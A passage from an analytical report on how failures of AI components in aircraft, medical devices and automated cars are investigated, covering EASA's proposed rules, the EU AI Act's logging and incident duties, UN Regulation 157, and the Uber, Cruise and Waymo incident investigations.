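EASA intended the concept paper as a basis for later rules. It took the first step toward them on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft for public comment. EASA describes the NPA as a new set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. This is a clear change in legal status, since the concept paper was only guidance.

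Public summaries indicate in outline what the NPA keeps. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability, safety risk mitigation and human oversight among the NPA's elements, and reports that it still classifies AI systems by their level of authority. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the NPA covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them, which matches Levels 1 and 2. The summaries do not mention recorded data, the validity of explanations or self-diagnosis, so they do not show whether the NPA keeps EXP-09, EXP-17 and HF-06, or whether EXP-17 now has a means of compliance.

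Ryan reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses in September. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. According to its terms of reference for the rulemaking, EASA expects to amend all related certification specifications, so applicants may not know their exact duties for some time.

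EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and knowledge), and Level 3 systems, where a person may be remote or absent. Issue 2 already noted that a fully autonomous system has no end user who needs explanations. For such systems, nobody would be present to receive the diagnosis that HF-06 describes, and investigators would depend more on records.

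### An attempt to show complete coverage

Published attempts to apply the objectives tend to concentrate on data and conditions of use. EASA's own use cases, including a visual landing guidance system developed with Daedalean, apply the guidelines only partially. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) addresses objectives including DM-08 and LM-16, which require applicants to show that their data are representative and their verification is complete. The ODD in the title is the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work.

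EASA suggests dividing this domain into small boxes, called hypercubes, and checking the density of the data and the stability of the model in each. Dividing each of n parameters into ten ranges gives 10ⁿ boxes. Three parameters, such as distance, height of the sun and rainfall, give 1,000 boxes, and eight give 100 million. Even ten images per box would then mean a billion images, so filling every box is not feasible once the domain has many dimensions. The paper calls the required evidence of completeness a "significant engineering hurdle" and proposes a method to deal with it.

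After the landing aid's miss, investigators could use such a map of the data to find the box for wet runways in low sun and count its images. An empty box would be only a candidate cause, like the gaps in the stop-sign data, until they had retrained the network and replayed the approach.

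## Duties to investigate in medical device standards and the EU AI Act

Most requirements in the industrial, automotive and aviation standards apply while developers are building a component. Medical device standards and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act also require manufacturers to act after a product fails in use. If a hospital reports that a program missed a patient's pneumonia, the manufacturer must investigate. It is less clear whether the manufacturer must also find out why the program missed it.

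### Problem resolution and corrective action for medical devices

IEC 62304 covers the life cycle of medical device software. Clause 9 of the consolidated edition from IEC (2015) sets out a process for resolving problems. The manufacturer investigates the problem (9.2), advises the relevant parties (9.3), makes changes through change control (9.4), keeps records (9.5), analyses problems for trends (9.6) and verifies the resolution (9.7). The headings of these subclauses do not mention causes.

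Suppose a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays keeps missing cases at one hospital. The trend analysis should reveal the pattern. The manufacturer could then lower the score threshold for an alert at that hospital, rerun the missed X-rays and confirm that each now triggers an alert. That would verify the resolution, but nobody would know why the scores were low there.

ISO 13485, the quality management standard for device makers, also requires corrective action, which means removing the cause of a problem so that it does not recur. Lowering an alert threshold would therefore not be enough. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's quality rules have incorporated the standard since February 2026.

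The Global Harmonization Task Force, a former group of regulators and manufacturers, issued guidance on corrective action that treats investigating a problem and identifying its root cause as separate steps in the improvement phase (GHTF, 2010). A manufacturer that follows this guidance must do more than describe the problem, but it could still record "unrepresentative training data" as the root cause without testing whether that is true.

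Device makers also manage risk under ISO 14971, and AAMI/BS 34971 gives guidance on applying that standard to machine learning. Like the safety analyses for cars, the resulting risk analysis gives investigators possible causes to test, and the manufacturer updates it with experience from use.

### A pneumonia detector that could recognise hospitals

A study of pneumonia detection shows how researchers can get from "unrepresentative data" to a cause they have tested. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, used X-rays from three US hospital systems:

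| Hospital system | X-rays | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University | 3,807 | 1.0% |

The performance measure was the AUC, the probability that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random X-ray without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. A network trained on images from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

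The researchers suspected that the network was using the hospital as a cue. Of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, about 92% of those with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. Imagine a program that knows nothing about lungs and simply scores every Mount Sinai image higher than every NIH image. It ranks a pair correctly when the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, and it ties when both are from the same system. Counting a tie as half:

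AUC ≈ 0.92 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.92 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

Sorting by hospital alone scored 0.861. Networks could also identify the hospital system from an image more than 99.9% of the time, so this cue was available to the pneumonia detector, but that did not yet show that the detector relied on it.

To test that, the researchers assembled training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each of the two systems. When the rates were equal, the network performed consistently on the Indiana images. When one system had ten times the rate of the other, the network did better on new images from the same two systems, but not on the Indiana images. This is much better evidence than a heat map because the researchers changed the suspected cause and compared the results. It supports the difference in pneumonia rates as a cause of the misleadingly high test score, but does not by itself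 identify which marks in the images showed the network where they came from.

A manufacturer that had pooled the images and discarded the hospital names could not have run this experiment. It might have seen the same drop in Indiana without being able to explain it.

### Logs under Article 12 of the AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers (roughly, manufacturers) of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many safety components of regulated products. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime.

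The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three purposes these logs must serve. They must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, help monitor the system after sale, and help the organisation using it monitor its operation. Finding the cause of a failure is not a separate purpose, though it arguably falls under the first two.

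The Act does not specify which data to record, as the appliedAI Institute points out in its advice for developers. The institute suggests identifying the inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, giving each dataset a unique identifier, and numbering each training run so that developers can reconstruct how they produced a model. These records would greatly help an investigator, and would let a manufacturer attempt an experiment like the one on pneumonia rates.

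A much less detailed log might also satisfy Article 12. It could contain the time, model version, image number and score for each X-ray. Investigators could use it to establish that the program gave a patient's X-ray a score of 0.31 and raised no alert. To investigate further, they would need the X-ray, which the hospital may not have kept.

A new standard, ISO/IEC 24970, may narrow this choice. It contains requirements for logging events in AI systems and an information model, a common structure for the records. It is intended for use with a risk management system, so a provider's view of the risks will probably influence what the provider logs. If nobody has identified the hospital as a source of risk, the log may not include the hospital.

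The vote on the draft closed on 11 February 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) page *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The German institute DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, already refers to ISO/IEC 24970:2026 and to a final draft of the European version. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* gave 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for that version, less than six months before Article 12 first applies.

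### Monitoring after sale under Article 72

Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale according to a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The European Commission originally had to lay down a binding template for these plans. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The stated aim is to let providers adapt monitoring to their own organisation.

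Whether a provider notices a problem therefore depends largely on what it chooses to measure. A plan that tracked only overall accuracy might not reveal a problem at one small hospital. A plan that compared hospitals would show where performance was low, which would give the provider a good place to start investigating but would not explain the cause.

### Serious incidents under Article 73

Article 73 of the EU AI Act, in the text now in force, requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, including deaths, serious harm to health and serious damage to property (European Commission, *Article 73*). Providers generally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of people's rights. The first report may be incomplete.

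The provider must report as soon as it has established a "causal link" between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats an incident or malfunction as causal if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. When a program misses pneumonia and the patient dies, the provider has to ask whether the doctor would have treated the patient if the program had raised an alert. The provider can answer that without knowing why the program gave the X-ray a low score.

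This test also has the weakness seen with the two obstacles on the simulated track. If a tired doctor would have overlooked the pneumonia even after an alert, the patient would have died anyway, and the program's error might not count as causal. The draft also allows for indirect and likely causes, which reduces this problem but probably does not remove it.

After reporting an incident, the provider must "without delay" carry out the necessary investigations of the incident and the system, including a risk assessment and corrective action. The article does not list finding the cause as a required step, so it is unclear whether a provider could stop after showing that a retrained network no longer makes the same mistake.

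The duty is broader in one respect than under ISO 26262. The draft guidance lists misclassifications as examples of incidents and malfunctions, and defines malfunction to include any function that does not perform as intended. A provider therefore could not close an investigation just because every part worked as released.

Authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. Retraining a series of networks to compare candidate causes could easily take longer, so authorities will often have to decide whether to restrict a product before anyone knows why it failed.

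### Altering a system before its causes are assessed

Article 73 also protects evidence by barring a provider from altering the system during an investigation "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes" before it informs the authorities. The article does not require the provider to wait for permission after giving notice. This restriction is the clearest sign in the article that somebody is expected to look for causes.

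The draft guidance lists factors for deciding whether a change counts as an alteration:

| Factor in the draft | Possible example for the pneumonia detector |
|---|---|
| Changes to components directly involved, including software updates | Sending a retrained network to every hospital |
| Changes to the availability of data needed for the investigation, such as overwriting training datasets | Correcting wrong labels in the only copy of the dataset |
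| Changes that make it harder to reconstruct the events | Deleting old logs or changing the program that scales the images |

The limit need not hinder experiments, because engineers can copy the weights and the dataset and alter the copies. But if the manufacturer repairs the system by correcting the labels in its only copy of the dataset and retraining, nobody can later compare networks trained with the old and new labels.

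The protection has two gaps. First, the article does not mention training data. The draft guidance does, but it is not final. The Commission was due to publish the guidance by August 2025 and had still not done so in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Second, the limit covers only what still exists when the incident occurs, so a provider that deleted the training images a year earlier would not have breached it.

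The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, the power to require operators to retain data and documents. The office can also require them to provide access to their systems and explain them. However, it mainly supervises systems built on a company's own general-purpose model and systems within very large online platforms or search engines. A system built on the provider's own general-purpose model would not normally fall under this supervision if it were in a medical device or a car, because the regulation excludes AI systems related to regulated products from the first category.

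### Products and application dates

The AI Act treats regulated products differently, and the missed wheelchair from the running example is largely outside its investigation duties. For products such as cars and aircraft, the Act leaves the details to the legislation for each sector:

| Product | Logging | Investigation after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device | Article 12, though the Commission may limit it where device law gives equal protection | Article 73 reporting only for infringements of fundamental rights |
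| Machinery | Future rules under the machinery regulation | The same future rules, which must reflect Articles 72 and 73 |
| Car or aircraft | Future sector rules corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 | Articles 72 and 73 do not apply directly |

A death caused by a missed diagnosis is reportable under medical device law rather than Article 73 of the EU AI Act. Article 73's duty to investigate follows from a report under that article, so it seems not to apply to such a death.

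The amending regulation postponed Article 12 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. The future rules for machinery must also apply by 2 August 2028. Articles 72 and 73 kept their original date of 2 August 2026. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date.

Formally, providers must already investigate serious incidents, more than a year before they have to build logging into their systems. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed together with Article 12, so it is hard to tell who has the duty now. The Act will generally cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the postponed rules take effect, and a manufacturer can keep selling new units of an older, unchanged design. Whether an older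 system's failures come under Article 73 could therefore depend on whether retraining its network counts as a significant design change.

### The recorder in UN Regulation 157

Cars with automated lane keeping already have to carry a recorder. UN Regulation 157, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate by themselves on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited. Each car needs a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), which UNECE requires to record at least these occurrences:

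- activation of the system, and deactivation with the reason, such as the driver steering or braking;
- requests for the driver to take over, with the reason;
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre;
- a minimum risk manoeuvre, which the car carries out by itself if the driver doesn't respond;
- a detected collision, or a signal that triggers the separate event data recorder;
- a severe failure of the system or the car;
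- certain lane changes and lane crossings.

For each occurrence, the recorder stores a flag, the reason where relevant, and the date and time. The software version must also be identifiable. The data must survive a crash of a specified severity and be protected against manipulation. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest.

The list does not include camera images, radar data or the objects the car detected. The time only has to be accurate to within one second. At 130 km/h, the highest speed for which the regulation gives a detection range, the car travels about 36 metres in one second.

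Suppose a car hits somebody standing beside a broken-down vehicle on a motorway. The record might look like this:

```
14:02:10   System activated
14:31:44   Detected collision
14:31:44   Event data recorder triggered
```

This shows that the system was driving and that no driver had taken over. The record contains no emergency manoeuvre, so branch C of the earlier fault tree, in which the software orders braking and the brakes fail, is unlikely. But the record would be the same whether the camera image did not show the person, the network missed the person, later software dropped the detection, or the braking software ignored it.

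The original aim was more ambitious. Slides by the UN working group's co-chair (Doherty (2021), in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*) describe a function whose data would help investigators "establish the cause of any crash" and find out what state the driver and the system were in. Later session reports, reproduced on the vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, focus on when the automated system was in control and treat liability as a possible use but not the primary goal. The required data fit the later aim better.

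### From recording a failure to explaining it

Additional records would let investigators separate the remaining possibilities one at a time:

| Record | What investigators could establish about the motorway crash |
|---|---|
| Occurrences and times | The system was driving and started no emergency manoeuvre |
| List of detected objects | Whether the braking software received a detection of the person |
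| Output of the network before filtering | Whether the network missed the person or later software dropped the detection |
| Camera images | Whether the person was visible, and whether the same network misses them again |
| Training data and records | Whether a gap or wrong label in the data led to the miss |

The items are listed roughly from least to most burdensome to record. If a car tracks 50 objects, uses 40 bytes for each and updates the list 20 times a second, the last 30 seconds take up 1.2 megabytes. Storing 2-megabyte images at the same rate would take up 1.2 gigabytes and raise more questions about privacy.

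Object data is therefore a likely next step, and regulators have discussed it. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a 7 May 2025 proposal on the subject from Germany and the European Commission. In June 2025, the UN's vehicle regulation forum endorsed a guidance document on these recorders. GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025) reports that experts were then exploring how to include recorder provisions in a broader regulation on automated driving.

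However, an object list has the same weakness as a log of detected faults, because it omits anyone the network missed. Investigators who have only the list have no image to replay, so they cannot tell whether the person was visible to the camera. EASA's recording objective for aircraft suits this problem better, because it calls for enough data to reconstruct inputs as well as outputs.

SAE International's *J3197_202107 Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice that defines a minimum set of data elements, notes that without a human driver, the automated system could be the only source of information about a collision. Its logger records events that meet a trigger threshold. A car that narrowly passes a person without braking may not trigger the logger, although an image of that near miss would have let engineers look for the cause before a collision.

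## Three road incidents and how far their causes were traced

The recorder that UN Regulation 157 requires stores little more than events and times. Developers of automated cars often keep much more for their own use, including video and a running log of what the software detected. Investigators in the United States used such records after a death in Tempe, Arizona; a collision in San Francisco in which a car dragged a pedestrian; and a series of incidents in which cars passed stopped school buses.

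### The death in Tempe in 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. Uber had fitted the vehicle, a Volvo SUV, with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the system's data and video. *Blind Spot*, a summary published by the training company DeepLearning.AI, adds details about the last second and a half.

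| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and labels her a vehicle | The car is travelling at about 45 mph |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | Changes the label, using "unknown object" and "bicyclist" as well as "vehicle" | The car slows slightly for a planned right turn |
| 1.5 | Treats her as a stationary object partly in the lane and plans to steer around her | |
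| 1.2 | Identifies a moving bicycle and determines that a collision is imminent | The car is travelling at about 40 mph |
| About 1 | | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Alerts the operator to a controlled slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | The operator begins to steer, at 39 mph |

The system detected the woman when the car was about 105 metres away, which was early enough to stop, since hard braking from 45 mph on a dry road takes roughly 30 metres. But it never labelled her a pedestrian or correctly predicted where she was going.

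The system used the labels to predict each object's path. It gave each object a goal typical of its class, so it generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It also took the object's earlier positions into account, but stopped using them whenever the label changed.

Suppose a person walks across the road at 1.4 metres per second. After two seconds of tracking, the system has recorded 2.8 metres of sideways movement and can predict that she will soon be in front of the car. If the label then changes from "unknown object" to "vehicle", the system stops using that record. It now predicts that a vehicle will drive along its own lane and pose no danger to the car. Each further change of label would make the system start a new record.

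Engineers can read this rule about earlier positions, change it, and test it by replaying the drive, as they can with the wrong constant in the braking program.

The delay before braking also came from the design. The system was not allowed to use emergency braking just to make an unavoidable collision less severe, and relied on the operator instead. According to *Blind Spot*, the developers had disabled emergency manoeuvres because they were known to behave erratically. Investigators also found that the system was designed to wait one second before responding to an emergency, so that false alarms would not cause needless braking. Immediate hard braking at 1.2 seconds would probably have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 10 and 20 mph, depending on how quickly the brakes built up force.

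### People and procedures at Uber

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road, rather than any of this software, as the probable cause. She was distracted by a television show she was streaming on her phone. Contributing causes were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. The NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing causes were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

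Several of these findings concern decisions that removed a layer of protection. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking during automated driving without fully replacing them. It had also reduced the crew from two operators to one, less than five months before the crash according to Fortune (2019). The company could have used its recordings to check whether operators were watching the road, but it rarely did.

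These count as root causes because correcting them could prevent similar deaths. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, whatever label the system gave the woman. Ending the search for causes there is reasonable for a test vehicle that everyone expects to make mistakes. A car without an operator would have needed another way to handle the same unstable labels.

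### Why the labels changed

The NTSB did not explain in its findings why the system kept changing the label. It treated the failure to classify the woman correctly as one of the system's "functional limitations", whose risk Uber should have managed. In ISO 21448's terms, this is a functional insufficiency, and the triggering condition is roughly a person pushing a bicycle across a street-lit road at night, away from a crosswalk.

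The design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, which may explain why the system never used the label "pedestrian", but it doesn't explain why the system switched between other labels. The system also combined lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and cameras, and gave priority to certain sensors and to more recent observations, so the label might have changed when a different sensor took priority. The combined outline of a person and a bicycle may also have fallen between the categories the system had learned.

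Engineers could have distinguished between these explanations by replaying the recorded data with one sensor removed at a time, or by simulating the same crossing without the bicycle. No such experiment appears in the NTSB's findings.

According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is useful evidence that the revision corrected the failure, but Uber had made extensive changes, so it does not show which of them corrected it. The comparison also came from the company whose software was under investigation.

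### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. It stopped, then started moving again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

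Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the technical root cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how the company had dealt with regulators and the media. Exponent's 86-page analysis appeared in redacted form with the law firm's report in January 2024.

Press accounts of the analysis seem to disagree about what the car perceived. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that it accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car. Carrier Management (2024) lists a failure to detect the woman's location as one of three technical errors. The likely explanation is that the accounts refer to different moments, since the car could have tracked her correctly before the impact and lost her position during it:

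| Stage | What the system determined | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before the impact | There is a pedestrian and another car ahead | Correct |
| At the impact | Something has hit the side of the car | The car had run into the woman |
| After the impact | The woman's position is unknown, and the car's own position is wrong | She was under the car |
| Response | Pull over | The car should have made an emergency stop |

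Pulling over may be sensible after a minor side collision, because it clears the lane, but in this case the car pulled over because its system had misclassified the impact. The errors may also have been connected, since a system that was no longer tracking the woman would have had little basis for determining which part of the car had hit her.

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023, before Exponent's analysis appeared, because the collision detection software could misclassify a collision like this one as a side impact and order the car to pull over when it should stay where it was. The recall was not prompted by the initial collision, which Exponent attributed to the other driver, whose car had thrown the woman into the Cruise car's path.

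The public accounts trace the technical cause only as far as the wrong classification. They do not explain why the software chose "side collision", or whether a learned component or a hand-written rule made that choice, though the redacted passages may. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that, according to the commissioned report, a human driver would have performed better. That supports treating the dragging as avoidable but does not help locate the fault.

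The press accounts need to be read with some caution. Luu compared five news stories with the law firm's report and suspected that four were written by people who had not read it.

The investigation of the organisation had limits too. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM. The firm's report documented Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's, so it would not have revealed whether a decision at GM contributed to the accident or the response.

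### Waymo's explanation for passing school buses

In US states such as Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around such a bus near children getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason for the investigation.

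Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted on 10 December and which covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that change, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to clear the road.

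Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. The first event that it later attributed to this behaviour took place on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating an increase in such passings. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed an update on all affected cars so that they would no longer put clearing the road ahead of remaining stopped. In a much simplified form, the change was:

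```
Before   If the car is blocking a priority vehicle: drive on

After    If a school bus has active signals: remain stopped
         Otherwise, if the car is blocking a priority vehicle: drive on
```

This fairly detailed diagnosis identifies a software change, a wrong internal conclusion, and the rule that turned that conclusion into dangerous behaviour. Waymo also says the behaviour appeared only with the August release, which is a prediction others can check.

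But Waymo does not explain why the new prediction method caused cars to be wrongly classified as blocking a stationary bus. It also does not state whether the method is a learned model, although this kind of prediction often is. The update may have corrected the error or only prevented cars from acting on it. Waymo left the recall form's "Description of the cause" field blank and put its explanation in the description of the defect.

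### Passings after the update

The Austin school district, Austin ISD, counted 19 passings since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo's letter of 5 November giving assurances about its software updates. Some of those five cars may not have had the update yet, since Waymo finished installing it on 17 November. That would not explain another passing on 1 December. The district told Reuters, in a story reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that this passing was a sign that the changes had not resolved the issue. School Transportation News reported 24 passings in Austin by mid-January 2026.

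The best-documented case happened on the morning of 12 January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. The car sent a remote assistance agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

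This differs from the cause in the recall report. Under the simplified rules above, the wrong answer would make the first condition false, so the updated car could drive on even if the update worked as intended. The remaining questions are why the software needed the agent's answer in daylight and clear weather, and why that answer was wrong. The agent's view of the scene, training and workload could all have contributed to the error. The preliminary report leaves the probable cause open, and no final report seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

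In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo completed the update, and that the agency will determine their causes. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. Further improvements could explain this, but a citation also requires somebody to record and report the passing, and schools close for the summer.

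### What the later passings imply about the first diagnosis

The finding that most incidents followed the update is weaker evidence than it seems. The August release was in broad use for only about nine weeks before the update was complete, while almost a year passed between the update and the recall query. If there were 10 incidents in those nine weeks and 15 in the next 50 weeks, then 60% of them would have come after the update even though the weekly rate had fallen by nearly three quarters. A fair comparison would also need the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus in each period. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of such encounters.

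Austin's figures suggest a similar but smaller improvement. The district's first 19 passings occurred over about 13 weeks, an average of 1.5 per week. The next five occurred over roughly eight weeks, which included the winter holidays. The numbers are too small to establish how much the update helped, but the passings continued after it.

At least three explanations fit the record:

- Waymo's diagnosis was right but covered only some of the passings, and others had different causes, such as a wrong answer from a remote agent.
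- The diagnosis was right, but the update did not work in every situation.
- The diagnosis was wrong or incomplete even for the early passings.

The 12 January case supports the first explanation, at least for that incident. Waymo's recall report also suggests it. Waymo submitted the report after the passing on 1 December, but the last of the 12 citations it linked to the behaviour was on 14 November. Either Waymo attributed the December passing to something else, or the police had not issued a citation for it.

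A similar passing before August 2025 would be a more serious challenge to the diagnosis. Claims Journal reports that Atlanta's public schools recorded six passings, but gives no dates for them. If any of them happened before the August release, that release could not have caused it. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, safety engineer Phil Koopman also asks whether the behaviour was new or had previously gone unnoticed, and argues that Waymo should already know the answer.

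Waymo could test its diagnosis by replaying the recorded encounters with the pre-August software, the August release, and the August release with only the new rule added. If the diagnosis is right, only the unmodified August release should pass the buses. The actual update also contained other improvements to behaviour around school buses, so a drop in passings after November cannot be attributed to the rule alone. The recall report mentions "successful validation" of the update but does not describe the validation.

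### Learned components, conventional software and people

The three investigations produced corrections at similar places:

| | Tempe | San Francisco | School buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong internal result | Changing labels, wrong predicted path | "Side collision" | "Blocking a priority vehicle" |
| Rule or procedure that made it dangerous | Discarding earlier positions, no emergency braking, one distracted operator | Pull over after a side collision | Clear the road for priority vehicles |
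| Where the public explanation stops | Why the labels changed | Why the software classified the impact wrongly | Why the prediction method gave that result, and what caused the later passings |
| Test of the proposed cause | Uber's comparison with extensively revised software | None described in public accounts | Software update, followed by more passings |

Investigators and companies mostly named causes in conventional software, procedures and human decisions, but this doesn't show that the learned components worked well. In Tempe, the rule that discarded earlier positions was harmful because the labels kept changing. In a fault tree, the rule and the changing labels would sit under an AND gate, so correcting either would break that path to the crash. The rule was easier to correct because an engineer could find and rewrite it.

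Correcting the rule first makes sense because a system that tolerates changing labels is safer whatever causes the changes. But the instability remains in the network and could contribute to a different failure. The school-bus update may have left a similar weakness. If the prediction method still misjudges when a car is blocking others, the error could affect how the car behaves around ambulances or public buses, where the new school-bus rule does not apply.

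The investigations also had different purposes. The NTSB looks for a probable cause so that it can recommend ways to prevent more accidents, and its Tempe recommendations were mostly about oversight of testing. A recall has to remove a safety defect, which a company can do by changing how a car responds to a wrong result, without establishing why a network produced it.

### Who had the data and the expertise

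In all three cases, the companies held most of the technical evidence. Uber had built the system that recorded the Tempe crash, and the NTSB used Uber's data and cameras to reconstruct the crash. Waymo owns every car in the recall and has the recordings and the software needed to replay them. Cruise had the same access to evidence and could also choose and pay its outside analysts.

According to Cruise's own statement, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits partly because Cruise had failed to disclose, in a meeting the morning after the accident, that the car had moved forward and dragged the woman. An agency that relied on Cruise's account might have investigated only the first impact, for which another driver was mainly to blame.

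NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about the school-bus incidents, requests video of each incident from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until 30 seconds after it. It also requires Waymo to describe the causal factors, the failure mechanism and every relevant design change since March 2020. The maximum penalty for failing to respond is about $139 million. This is a stronger demand for causes than most of the standards contain, although the explanation comes from the company being investigated.

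Outsiders may not be able to check that explanation. In a separate inquiry about a car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, Waymo's public response to similar questions has a blank space after every question, apparently because of redactions. NHTSA may have the full answers, but independent engineers can't see them.

Because the school buses had their own cameras, Austin's school district could count passings without access to Waymo's data and could report that the passings continued after the update. Bus cameras provide an independent check on whether a correction worked, but they cannot show why a car drove on.

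### Intermediate outputs compared with explanations of networks

An intermediate output is a result that one part of a system passes to the next, such as a label, a predicted path or a collision type. In all three cases, these outputs seem to have been more useful than explanations of what happened inside a network. The published findings rely on recorded labels, positions and decisions, and none appears to use a heat map, a SHAP list or an experiment with a network's internal values.

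The Tempe crash is the clearest example. The system's recorded outputs showed that it detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, mispredicted her path until the last moments, and then held back emergency braking. Those two failures need different corrections from a missed detection. A recorder like the one in UN Regulation 157 would not have shown whether the system missed her, mispredicted her path or held back the brakes.

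NHTSA takes a similar approach in its letter to Waymo. It calls for video synchronised with the car's planned paths and the predicted trajectories of other road users. If these do not fully explain the car's behaviour, Waymo must add views of "perception, planning, or other elements" that influenced the decision. NHTSA also requires a brief explanation of each decision, which investigators could compare with the recorded outputs.

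This evidence supports a limited version of the claim. Nobody seems to have tried both approaches on the same incident and compared the results, so explanation methods might also have helped. They might have been most useful where the investigations stopped, because intermediate outputs can show which component produced a wrong result but not why. For example, engineers could have used activation patching to look for the part of Uber's network that switched between labels.

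Tracing the causes also required records that even a detailed log of the neural networks would not contain. In Tempe, investigators determined the probable cause from video of the operator and her phone records. In Austin, the question sent to a human remote agent and the agent's answer explain why the car drove on.

Investigators may also look for causes only where there are records. If a system logs labels and paths but not the images used to produce the labels, they will probably find faults in the handling of labels more often than faults in the network that produced them. Keeping the sensor data reduces this bias because engineers can re-examine the network later with new methods.

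### End-to-end models

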